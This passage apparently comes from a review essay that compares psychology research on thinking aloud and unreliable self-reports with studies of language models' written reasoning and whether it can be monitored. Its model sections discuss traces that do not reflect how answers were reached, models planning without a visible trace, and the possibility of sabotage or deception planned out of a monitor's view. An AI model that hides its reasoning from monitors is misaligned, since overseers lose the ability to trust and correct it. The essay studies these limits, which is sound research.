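Most experiments also give people a single task without interruptions. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people play a code-breaking game similar to Mastermind and interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds with a small matching task. People who thought aloud took longer than the control group to respond to the interruptions. Thinking aloud also affected how many codes people broke, but the effect depended on whether a sound, a visual signal or both announced the interruption. The effect did not depend on whether each guess had a time limit.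 This agrees with the meta-analysis, in which the 12 think-aloud studies with time limits gave much the same results as the 35 without.

### The dispute over insight problems

The longest argument about reactivity concerns insight problems. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) define these as problems that an average person can solve but will probably get stuck on before suddenly seeing the answer. In one of their examples, a man and his son are in a car accident. The father is killed, and the doctor who attends the boy gasps, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. People who fail to solve the problem know that doctors can be mothers, but they don't think of it.

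Schooler and colleagues thought speaking might make such failures more common. Talking might draw people's attention to what they already have in mind and away from a memory search they can't report, so that they keep working on their first interpretation and miss an emerging idea. Schooler had earlier found a similar effect with faces, which people recognized less well after describing them, and had named it *verbal overshadowing*.

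Earlier studies suggested that people have little access to whatever precedes an insight. In a 1937 study, people thinking aloud usually went quiet just before they solved the problem. In 1987, Metcalfe and Wiebe asked people to rate how close they were to a solution. The ratings were accurate for problems solved by analysis, but people had little idea when they were about to solve an insight problem.

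In their first experiment, Schooler and colleagues interrupted people who were working on insight problems and asked them either to describe their strategies or to do something unrelated. Those who described their strategies solved significantly fewer problems. A second experiment showed that the other group's advantage did not come from having a break. In the third, people who thought aloud continuously, without instructions to report anything in particular, did worse than silent solvers on insight problems but not on other problems. In a fourth experiment, encouraging people to consider alternative approaches did not remove the effect.

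Ericsson (2002) replied in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non-verbal experience without reactivity* that overshadowing comes from telling people what to say. In the face experiments, participants had to describe every facial feature in as much detail as possible for five minutes, which is very different from saying whatever comes to mind. This explanation works well for faces and may also cover Schooler's first experiment, in which people had to describe their strategies. It works much less well for the third experiment, because people could say what they liked.

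Fleck and Weisberg (2003) looked for the effect on insight problems and didn't find it. In *The Use of Verbal Protocols in the Study of Insight*, they gave three such problems to 45 people who thought aloud and 22 who worked silently. Nearly the same proportion of each group solved each problem. On the Lilies problem, successful participants who thought aloud were faster than those who worked silently. Fleck and Weisberg had also found no overshadowing on the candle problem, another classic insight task. But with only 22 silent participants, the experiment could easily miss a true difference of 20 percentage points.

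The Lilies problem may also not require the kind of thinking Schooler and colleagues had in mind. Fleck and Weisberg classified how the speakers reached their solutions, and 93% of those who solved it used logic. On the other two problems, people mostly imagined or drew the situation. If people can reason their way to the answer, there may be no hidden process for speech to disturb. But the speakers' protocols are the only evidence of how anyone solved the problems, and speaking may itself have pushed people towards logic.

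Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010), in *Verbalization and problem solving*, tested whether the effect of thinking aloud depends on whether a problem requires insight or on whether it is spatial or verbal. Forty people worked silently and 40 thought aloud on 32 problems. Some problems required insight and some did not, and half of each kind were verbal and half spatial. Speaking did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but whether a problem required insight made no detectable difference. If this is right, some earlier findings may have had less to do with insight than with the difficulty of talking about shapes while trying to rearrange them. However, the meta-analysis found plain thinking aloud to be nonreactive even after allowing for whether tasks were visual.

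*Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) reports by far the largest effects. In the study, 120 students each had up to ten minutes to solve one problem. Half got an insight problem, in which they had to move one line in a five-line picture of a deer so that the deer looked in a different direction. The other half got an arithmetic puzzle in which letters stand for numbers. For each problem, 30 students worked silently and 30 spoke.

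Speaking lowered the success rate on the deer problem from 57% (17 students) to 13% (4 students), but raised it on the number puzzle from 30% (9 students) to 80% (24 students). Across both problems, 43% of the silent students and 47% of the speakers succeeded, so an overall average would have hidden two large, opposite effects.

Macchi and colleagues conclude that people solve insight problems through goal-directed but unconscious analysis, and that speaking interferes with it by demanding conscious effort. Their experiment can't establish this, because it used only one problem of each kind. The deer problem is visual and the number puzzle isn't, so the results fit Gilhooly's explanation just as well. The two problems surely differ in other ways too.

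The instructions are a further difficulty. Macchi and colleagues describe their method as the standard think-aloud procedure, but they also asked students to explain the procedure they were using. That is Level 3 verbalization, which Ericsson and Simon had always expected to change performance. The improvement on the number puzzle matches the studies of explanation in the meta-analysis. The sharp drop in performance on the deer problem suggests that explaining can also do great harm on at least some problems, but it is weak evidence about thinking aloud without explaining. A third group told only to say their thoughts aloud would have made the experiment much more informative.

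Macchi and colleagues also review an experiment by Ball and others on spatial insight problems. People who thought aloud did about as well as people who worked silently, but those who kept repeating a fixed sequence of numbers did better than either group. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the repetition interrupting inner speech, which the silent solvers were also using. If they are right, putting thoughts into words can interfere with insight whether people do it aloud or silently.

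Thinking aloud probably makes people worse at solving some problems often called insight problems, but insight itself may not be the cause. Schooler's third experiment is still the best evidence that insight is the cause, because it used plain thinking aloud and found no harm to performance on ordinary problems.

### The effect of having to explain

Research on learning gives a better idea of how much asking for an explanation can affect performance. In these studies, students read a text or work through problems, and some of them have to explain the material to themselves as they go. Across 69 such comparisons, with 5,917 participants, the average benefit of explaining was g = 0.55. Like d, g measures a difference in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. This means the average student who explained did better than about 71% of the comparison group. The benefit is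 roughly nine times the size of the average effect of thinking aloud, and in the opposite direction.

The two figures measure slightly different things. Most studies of self-explanation test what people learned, whereas studies of thinking aloud usually measure success on the task itself. The self-explanation researchers also excluded experiments that reminded people to keep talking, in order to keep the two methods apart. Still, the comparison shows why a small change in wording matters. An experimenter who says "tell me why you did that" is giving something close to a lesson, even though the request may seem to collect the same data as "tell me what you're thinking."

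Extra time accounts for some of the benefit, though probably not all of it. In one experiment, eighth-graders who explained each line of a text about the circulatory system learned more than classmates who read each line twice, but they also took almost twice as long. Across the studies that reported times, the benefit was 0.72 when the explainers took longer and 0.41 when both groups took about the same time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

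Students who produced their own explanations did better, by 0.35, than students who received explanations from a teacher or a program, so the benefit does not come only from the extra information in an explanation. Prompts to explain a concept in the material helped, while prompts for students to explain their own planning or performance had no detectable benefit, although fewer studies tested the second kind. This suggests that people learn more from explaining how something works than from explaining what they themselves did or planned to do.

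### Using a silent control

Russo and colleagues advised researchers to check for reactivity, which in practice means adding a silent control group to each study that uses protocols. They hoped that enough of these comparisons would eventually produce a list of tasks on which thinking aloud is known not to cause reactivity, so later researchers could skip the check.

A study that finds no significant difference may have had too few participants to detect one. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, argue that researchers who want to show that a method is harmless need an equivalence test. In an ordinary test, the researcher assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against this. In an equivalence test, the researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, say five percentage points, and then needs evidence that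 the true difference is smaller than that. A small study will usually fail an equivalence test because it provides too little evidence.

Godfroid and Spino applied both kinds of test to advanced learners of English who read short texts containing made-up words. Of these learners, 28 thought aloud and 46 read silently. Thinking aloud did not affect how well they understood the texts, but it slightly improved their ability to recognize the made-up words later.

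Thinking aloud can also change how people think without changing their accuracy. Russo and colleagues cite an experiment by Biehal and Chakravarti in which people chose between products. Those who thought aloud chose the same products as those who stayed silent, but they tended to compare one attribute at a time across brands, while the silent group more often considered one brand at a time. This difference doesn't matter for predicting what people choose, but the protocols would give a misleading picture of how silent shoppers choose, even if every word in them were accurate.

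When some distortion is unavoidable, Russo and colleagues suggest wording the instructions to minimize the harm. They consider a change in how people solve the problem the worst distortion, followed by leaving thoughts out of the report and then by taking longer. Researchers should therefore tell people not to hurry, and that thinking naturally matters more than reporting everything. Warm-up practice also helps, because researchers then seldom have to interrupt a silence with a reminder to talk.

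## Does writing out its reasoning change what a model answers?

Psychologists can't get a fresh attempt by giving someone the same anagram twice, so they have to use different people or different problems to compare thinking aloud with working silently. The comparison is easier with models because an earlier attempt doesn't affect a later one unless someone puts it in the prompt, so researchers can give one model the same problems with reasoning on and off. But keeping a model silent can be harder. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, some reasoning models keep reasoning after being told to answer directly, and some discard a correct answer supplied in the prompt and start reasoning again.

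### Where writing helps

Writing out its reasoning improves a model's answers mainly in mathematics and other symbolic tasks. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites a 2024 review by Sprague and colleagues that found small gains or none on most other benchmarks.

The benefit also depends on how many steps a problem takes. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. One model learned to write out a solution before the answer, and another learned to give only the answer. Both solved every problem of up to four operations. The answer-only model's accuracy fell to 85% at eight operations, 58% at ten and 25% at fifteen, while the model that wrote out its solutions stayed above 98%. We would expect this pattern if a forward pass can carry out only a few dependent steps.

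When a model can already solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, writing it out adds little. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a test with cognitive reflection problems, which have a tempting wrong answer. Writing out the reasoning helped early ChatGPT models avoid the wrong answer, but they still solved most of the problems when told to give the shortest possible answer. According to the 2026 survey, reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times more text than other models on trivial problems, for a marginal gain.

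### Tasks on which verbal thinking hurts people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used research on people to predict when writing out reasoning would make models' answers worse. They chose six tasks that psychologists had found people do worse on when they think in words. They expected models to do worse too, but only where the cause also applied to models. For example, faces are hard to describe in words for both people and models. Limited working memory is a human problem, because a model has access to everything in its prompt.

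The table gives results for one model, GPT-4o. The contradiction figures come from one of three sets of sentences, and the apartment figures come from the choices in which one apartment was most clearly the best.

| Task | Effect of verbal thinking on people | GPT-4o without a trace | GPT-4o with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits an artificial grammar | Less accurate | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
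| Picking out a face seen before | Less accurate | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | Slower to learn | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes through the list |
| Spotting a contradiction | Less accurate | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Matching water levels so that two tilted glasses spill together | Less accurate than imagining the movement | 38% correct | 40% correct |
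| Choosing the best of four apartments | Worse choices | 80% correct | 87% correct |

Liu and colleagues predicted that writing a trace would hurt performance on the first three tasks. In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. Seven of the eight models that they tested with and without a trace did worse with one, though often by only a few points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no reliable change. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points, compares OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, with a different model, GPT-4o, answering directly. The 23.1-point drop within GPT-4o is closer to a comparison with a silent control because the model is the same in both conditions.

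The task with exceptions offers the best clue to how writing out reasoning can hurt. The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique color that identified it exactly. GPT-4o usually had all ten right by the second or third pass when it didn't write a reasoning trace. When it did, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule, even though the correct answers were in its prompt. Liu and colleagues think that writing led the model to look for a general rule, as having to explain does in people.

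The parallel with people is weaker for faces. Verbal overshadowing in people is an effect on memory, and participants choose a face after the experimenter has taken the original away. The models had no such delay, so forgetting the picture can't explain what went wrong. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had to change the human tasks to fit models, and that those changes might explain why the other three tasks showed no consistent harm.

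### Newer models

Later work supports the broad conclusion that writing out reasoning can make answers worse, but it doesn't settle whether each of these effects persists. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model, on another artificial grammar. It reports no significant difference in what the two had learned about the rules, but the test had only seven questions and the study again compared different models.

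*BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, reports both gains and losses from extended thinking. Extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker meant, where a model has to look past the literal wording. It hurt on some trick questions and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right but further reasoning led it to a wrong one. Whether a change counts as harm can also depend on the task. If reasoning weakens the influence of statistical patterns that a model has learned, it will lower scores on an artificial grammar task, but it may be welcome when the patterns are stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) was prompted by Liu and colleagues' grammar result and found that reasoning reduced this kind of bias in some cases.

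When a model acts as an agent, its reasoning can cause mistakes before it gives an answer. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares a coordinating agent with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the agent sometimes confidently did a calculation wrong in its trace when it should have run code. It also sometimes rewrote a neutral search query to confirm an existing assumption. In one case, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never tried to fetch it. These failures are easier to monitor because the mistaken assumption appears in the trace before the action that seems to follow from it.

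### How much models can do without writing

To measure how well models answer without a reasoning trace on a single scale, researchers use a method that the evaluation group METR developed for longer tasks. They estimate how long each problem would take a person, then find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Ryan Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* applied this method in December 2025 to easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person 3.5 minutes, and the longest time reached by any model had been doubling about every nine months. A model estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of minutes.

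GPT-6 Astra then went far above the trend. For the work behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on problems without letting them write out their reasoning. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model in the test had got past about six minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Going from six to 40 minutes is 2.7 doublings, or two years of progress at the rate Greenblatt measured. This comparison is rough because his problems differ from AISI's.

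A problem that takes a person forty minutes may involve fewer dependent steps than that time suggests. People spend much of it trying approaches that fail and writing out algebra, and a model may recognize the type of problem immediately. Still, the change is too large to be explained by rough estimates of human time. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better no-trace reasoning to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity, which means more accurate text prediction. Developers want models to predict text well, so we should expect no-trace ability to keep rising even if nobody aims for it.

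Monitors can therefore rely on the argument from necessity for fewer tasks each year. A newer model may be able to form a plan internally that an older model had to write down. Mathematics problems are an imperfect guide to how much sabotage or deception a model can plan without writing, because those tasks may need fewer steps or different ones.

### Why a large effect is good news for a monitor

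When speaking changes how people do a task, as it did with mental addition in Russo and colleagues' experiment, their think-aloud reports become less useful as a record of silent thinking. Monitoring a model doesn't require knowing how it would have worked without writing out its reasoning, because developers deploy reasoning models with reasoning on, and the monitor reads the trace from the same run that produced the answer. Monitoring does require that the text help produce the answer, which is probably the case if the model does much better with a trace than without one.

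By the same reasoning, harm is evidence too. Let h be the share of problems that writing turns from wrong to right, and k the share that it turns from right to wrong. Then

accuracy with a trace − accuracy without one = h − k

GPT-4o's accuracy on artificial grammars fell by 23.1 points when it wrote out its reasoning, so at least 23.1% of its answers changed. A difference of zero is harder to interpret, because writing may have changed no answers or may have corrected as many as it spoiled. Models' answers also vary from run to run, so researchers need to repeat each condition before they attribute a changed answer to the trace.

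Traces can raise a model's accuracy on average without affecting every answer. Suppose a model solves 25% of a set of problems without a trace and 75% with one. It might have reached up to a third of those correct answers anyway, and the traces for those answers may have had no effect on them. A monitor can't tell from reading a single trace whether it affected the answer.

The gain might also come from the extra forward passes rather than the words. As Puduppully and colleagues recount, Goyal and colleagues found in 2024 that models could benefit from a meaningless "pause" token if it was used throughout their training. In the same year, Pfau and colleagues replaced written reasoning with filler tokens on a synthetic task. The models lost very little accuracy, because the parts of that task can be solved in parallel. Filler did not make up for the loss of reasoning in which each step depends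 on the one before. So a gain from written reasoning is better evidence that the content matters when the task has many dependent steps than when it can be split into parallel parts.

### Editing the trace

Researchers can test more directly whether a trace's content matters by changing it and seeing what happens to the answer. They can cut the trace off halfway and make the model answer, insert a mistake and let the model continue, or paraphrase the trace. If the answer stays the same after a paraphrase, the model wasn't relying on a code hidden in its choice of words. Paraphrasing would miss the code that Levy and colleagues imagined, in which a program writes every number ten too high, because a good paraphrase keeps the numbers.

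In experiments by Lanham and colleagues in 2023, cutting or corrupting a model's own trace often left its answer unchanged, though how often depended on the task. Sometimes an unchanged answer will mean that the model didn't use its trace, but the model may also have corrected the mistake, or the damaged part may have repeated something stated elsewhere. A changed answer is easier to interpret, since it shows that the content of the trace affects the answer.

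*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests models on theory-of-mind tasks, which require working out what someone believes or wants. Longer traces went with more failures, and limiting their length reduced the failures, so the extra writing was probably causing some of them rather than just reflecting harder questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often started from the options and worked backwards to a justification instead of deducing the answer. Making a model reason first and match its conclusion to the options afterwards countered this. A trace written backwards from an option may still affect the answer, but it misrepresents where the answer came from.

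### Correct answers with invalid traces

These experiments measure a trace by its effect on the answer because no program can reliably check whether ordinary prose is a sound derivation. Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, avoided this problem by using iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that records which quantities depend on which. In one of its problems, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the gut), and the number of manatees in a salt marsh is three more than the number of ilea in each manatee. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. The task is to find the total number of organs in the marsh, replacing each result with its remainder after division by 23. There are 21 manatees, each with 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which leaves a remainder of 16. Then 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

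A trace is valid if it defines every quantity before using it, computes each one from the right inputs, gets the arithmetic right and ends with the quantity in the question. The checker rejects a trace that uses a wrong input, even if the total is correct. For example, a model that should add the number of salivary glands to the number of ilea could add the number of manatees instead and still get the right total, because there are 21 salivary glands and 21 manatees.

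The researchers trained models about the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. The main model saw only valid traces in training. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. Training for twice as long barely changed this.

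Of those 750 traces, 366 were visibly faulty, mostly because the checker couldn't parse them. The other 384 looked fine line by line and failed only when compared with the problem. In 234 of these, a step used the wrong quantity but the value came out the same, as in the manatee example. In 119, a wrong value didn't affect the answer because the model later multiplied by zero. Wrap-around arithmetic makes both coincidences common, and a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

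An invalid trace isn't necessarily unfaithful. A model that used the wrong quantity and reached the right answer by chance may have followed exactly the steps it wrote. Puduppully and colleagues say they don't measure faithfulness. Their result undermines the inference from a correct answer to a sound derivation, particularly on unfamiliar problems. Validity still predicted correctness on those problems. By their counts for 23 operations, the model correctly answered 94% of the problems with a valid trace and 32% of those with an invalid one.

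They then trained other models on damaged traces. For the "swapped" model, each problem came with the trace of an unrelated problem. For the "scrambled" models, the words and numbers in the opening sentences were in random order, but the remaining sentences were intact. None of these models produced a valid trace.

| Training traces | Accuracy, familiar problems (up to 15 operations) | 15 operations only | 20 operations | 23 operations |
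|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None (answer only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The swapped model got 82% of familiar problems right, but the model with no trace did better, at 88%. Most of the familiar problems were short enough to solve without writing, and on longer ones the swapped model did little better than always answering 0, so its traces gave it no help. Its 82% does show that a model can write a fluent solution to some other problem while getting its answer by other means, which is about the worst case for anyone reading the trace. In the group's earlier maze experiments, swapped traces had worked as well as real ones. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder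 iGSM problems need more steps in sequence, so the content of the trace matters more, which fits the argument from necessity.

They also tested whether leaving out unnecessary steps, which readers might take for a sign of planning, shows that a model planned. Earlier researchers had noticed that iGSM models calculate only the quantities a question needs, but the traces used to train those models did the same. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated everything, only 40% of its own traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the main model. They also gave the main model familiar-looking problems but changed which quantity it had to find. It then sometimes calculated things that only the original question would have required. They conclude that a trace without unnecessary steps doesn't establish that the model planned.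 Even in the harder version of this test, though, about 90% of the correctly answered problems had no unnecessary steps. The model seems to avoid such steps partly by selecting what it needs and partly out of habit.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from small models and synthetic problems to frontier systems. They say researchers must test those systems' traces directly. They also accept that imperfect traces may still be useful for monitoring, and that a model may have reasoned well internally even if its trace is invalid. But the problem may extend beyond toy models. They cite a 2022 experiment in which Uesato and colleagues had people mark errors in models' written solutions to ordinary school mathematics problems. Models rewarded only for final answers got about as many answers right as models rewarded for their steps, but more of their correct answers rested on wrong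 steps. Developers train today's reasoning models mostly on final answers.

The model with 30% of its sentences scrambled is the clearest example of a trace that improves answers without being fully readable. On 15-operation problems it scored 75%, against 25% for the model that wrote nothing, yet each of its traces opened with a jumble that no reader could follow, even if the later lines made sense. A gain from writing is therefore evidence that a trace matters, but not that its sentences accurately describe the model's reasoning. To test their accuracy, researchers need to know independently what influenced the answer. They can, for instance, plant an influence and check whether the report mentions it. Psychologists were doing this with people long before anyone tried it with models.

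## What people's reports leave out or invent

Researchers can test whether people know what influenced them by influencing them and then asking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments that allowed this test and added several of their own. Typically, the experimenter varies one thing between groups, such as whether a story includes a certain passage. If the groups then respond differently, that thing affected at least some people. The experimenter also asks people what influenced them and compares their answers with the measured effect.

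### Planting an influence and asking about it

In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, perhaps because they were used to looking at everything before choosing. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly. Because the pairs were identical, no feature of the stockings, such as the weave, could explain the preference.

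In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean–moon," and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing that pair made them more likely to say "Tide." Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly, about a third said that the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports were unreliable too. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for one word the number of students who reported an effect was more than twice the number the pair could have influenced.

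The detergent experiment also shows how hard it is to prove that any one person's explanation is wrong. If 10% of students say "Tide" without learning the word pair and 20% say it after learning the pair, then about half of the second group's "Tide" answers would have been given anyway. For those students, "my mother uses Tide" may be the whole explanation. We know many answers left out a cause, but we can't tell which ones.

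People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. In a third experiment, 152 students read a scene from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies lacked a description of the baby's messy crib. Average ratings of the scene's emotional impact differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

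### Participants compared with outside observers

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have influenced them, not by remembering what did. If so, an outsider who knows only the general situation should answer just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. They varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, and whether it mentioned excellent grades, a serious car accident, or her spilling coffee on the interviewer's desk. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would influence their own ratings.

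| Rating | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, and so did the observers (.98). It is common knowledge that good grades should make a person seem intelligent. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the actual effects, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. A monitor's designers face a similar question about how much a trace adds to what the prompt already reveals.

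The experiment is weaker evidence than those correlations suggest. Each correlation is calculated from only five points, one for each detail. By the usual formula, a correlation of .11 from five points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.86 to .90. The figures are also group averages. One reader may have correctly reported that the coffee put them off, and another that it didn't, but the average would hide that both were right. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the comparison with observers is confounded, and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. Two people can also give the same answer when one is remembering and the other is guessing.

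Nisbett and Wilson also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and their predictions were generally no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Ericsson and Simon's reply

Ericsson and Simon accepted most of these results in 1980 but denied that the results discredited verbal reports in general. They argued that participants could not have remembered the answers to many of the questions. In one of the experiments, men who had taken a pill that supposedly caused palpitations tolerated four times as much electric current as men who could blame their symptoms only on the shocks. When the experimenter asked a man in the pill group why he had taken more than average, he typically gave a reply such as that he had built radios as a boy and perhaps got used to shocks. But he had never seen the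 other group, so he could not have known why he differed from it by remembering his own thoughts. Similarly, a reader of the novel could not remember how the scene would have felt without the crib.

Ericsson and Simon also objected that many of the questions came too late, after the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory. One of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review shows how badly delay can distort a report. Goethals and Reckman recorded high school students' opinions on busing children to other schools for racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed the subject with a persuasive student whom the researchers had planted, and many changed their minds. The researchers then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check. On average, students who had favored busing recalled having opposed it. Students who had not joined a discussion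 remembered their opinions accurately.

Ericsson and Simon's third point was that people can't report what they never attended to. They applied it to a 1931 experiment by Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked around the room. Within 45 seconds, they had typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards. Ericsson and Simon noticed that everyone who didn't mention the hint described the solution as coming to them in a single step. Perhaps the hint led them to the solution so directly that they had no intermediate thought to report.

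This explains why people omitted the real hint, but not why some of them credited a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. Everyone to whom Maier showed both hints said that the useless one had helped and the real one had not. They were presumably inferring what must have helped, as Nisbett and Wilson maintained.

Ericsson and Simon's first point covers most of Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments, which depended on differences between groups that no participant could observe. The point about delay covers fewer of them, since the interviewer asked about the stockings as soon as people had chosen, and the students could still recall their word pairs. The point about attention is the hardest to assess, because nobody had recorded what the participants attended to. Ericsson and Simon acknowledged that they could only speculate about it until someone ran suitable experiments. Without an independent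 record, the argument can become circular, because we infer whether people attended to an influence from whether they mention it.

The reply leaves two problems unresolved. First, people who had no memory to consult seldom said so, and gave a plausible answer instead. Second, Ericsson and Simon had defended the accuracy of what people say while thinking, but not its completeness. If the position of a pair of stockings can affect a choice without anyone attending to it, even a perfectly conducted think-aloud session would not have revealed that effect.

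### Checking reports against behavior

Ericsson and Simon found only one study claiming that people's concurrent reports contradicted their behavior. In it, Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people placed about 72% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or nearly equivalent rule on only 48% of trials, so they seemed to know more than they could state.

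Dulany and O'Connell pointed out that half of all guesses would also be correct. If people know the right pile on a share k of the trials and guess on the rest, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.718, so k = 0.436

That is 44%, close to the 48% of trials on which people stated a suitable rule. Dulany and O'Connell also checked the stated rules in detail and found that people put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This consistency is impressive, but people may feel obliged to follow a rule they have just announced.

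Response times offer another check, because some methods take longer than others. In 1998, Siegler and Stern gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5, which a child can solve by adding and subtracting or by noticing that the last two numbers cancel out. As Siegler (2006) describes in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, the researchers filmed the children, timed each answer, and asked immediately afterwards how the child had solved the problem. If a child answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating, and said they hadn't calculated, the researchers counted this as using the shortcut. If the child was just as fast but claimed to have calculated, the researchers counted it as using the shortcut unconsciously.

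The researchers tested 39 children and continued with the 31 who had not used the shortcut in the first session. The children came once a week for eight weeks. In four of the sessions, one group received only problems that the shortcut could solve, while the other received a mixture.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported it. Their solution times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unconscious use to less than three seconds on that problem. According to *Unconscious Insights*, an article on the same experiment, 80% of the children who received only shortcut problems reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it, so they had not lacked the words to describe it.

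This result is harder for Ericsson and Simon to explain than the stocking result, because the children were describing a single short problem they had just finished. Their theory allows for the children leaving out the shortcut, since noticing that two numbers cancel may happen too quickly to leave a step they could report. But the children also described a calculation they had not had time to complete.

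Siegler's later computer simulation of the experiment suggests a more charitable interpretation. In the simulation, the shortcut first appears as an interruption. The program starts to calculate, notices the matching numbers and breaks off. A child who did this and said "I added" would be partly right. The simulation can describe a method only when

number of times used × average time taken > threshold

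With a threshold of 10, for instance, a 12-second calculation would be reportable on its first use, but a three-second shortcut only on its fourth. Siegler and his colleague designed the program to reproduce the children's behavior, so its success doesn't establish that children's reports work this way. The rule does suggest that new, fast methods are the most likely to go unreported.

### Suggested strategies and invented reasons

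Adults doing simple arithmetic often can't be sure whether they remembered an answer or quickly worked it out, so suggestion can influence what they report. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, varied how the instructions described the ways people solve such problems. People more often claimed to have used whichever method the instructions favored, whether that was remembering the answer or following a procedure such as counting.

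Some of the additional claims may have been true, because the instructions may also have changed what people did. In *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) had 64 adults solve single-digit multiplication problems, telling them sometimes to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. Half of them also reported their methods. The instructions most influenced the people who were least fluent at arithmetic. Biased reports can still be informative. In *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects in arithmetic*, people's own ratings of how they solved the problems predicted their performance better than any other measure. But those participants were fairly good at arithmetic, and according to the article, the ratings might work less well for people who are not.

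The clearest cases of invention come from research on *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that they have not received what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues introduced the idea in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on three trials per person, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and no more than about a quarter even including those they reported later.

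Most of the rest explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned a detail that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In these cases, unlike in the detergent experiment, we know that a particular person's stated reason didn't cause their choice. The researchers found that people's explanations of choices they had not made were about as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of their real choices.

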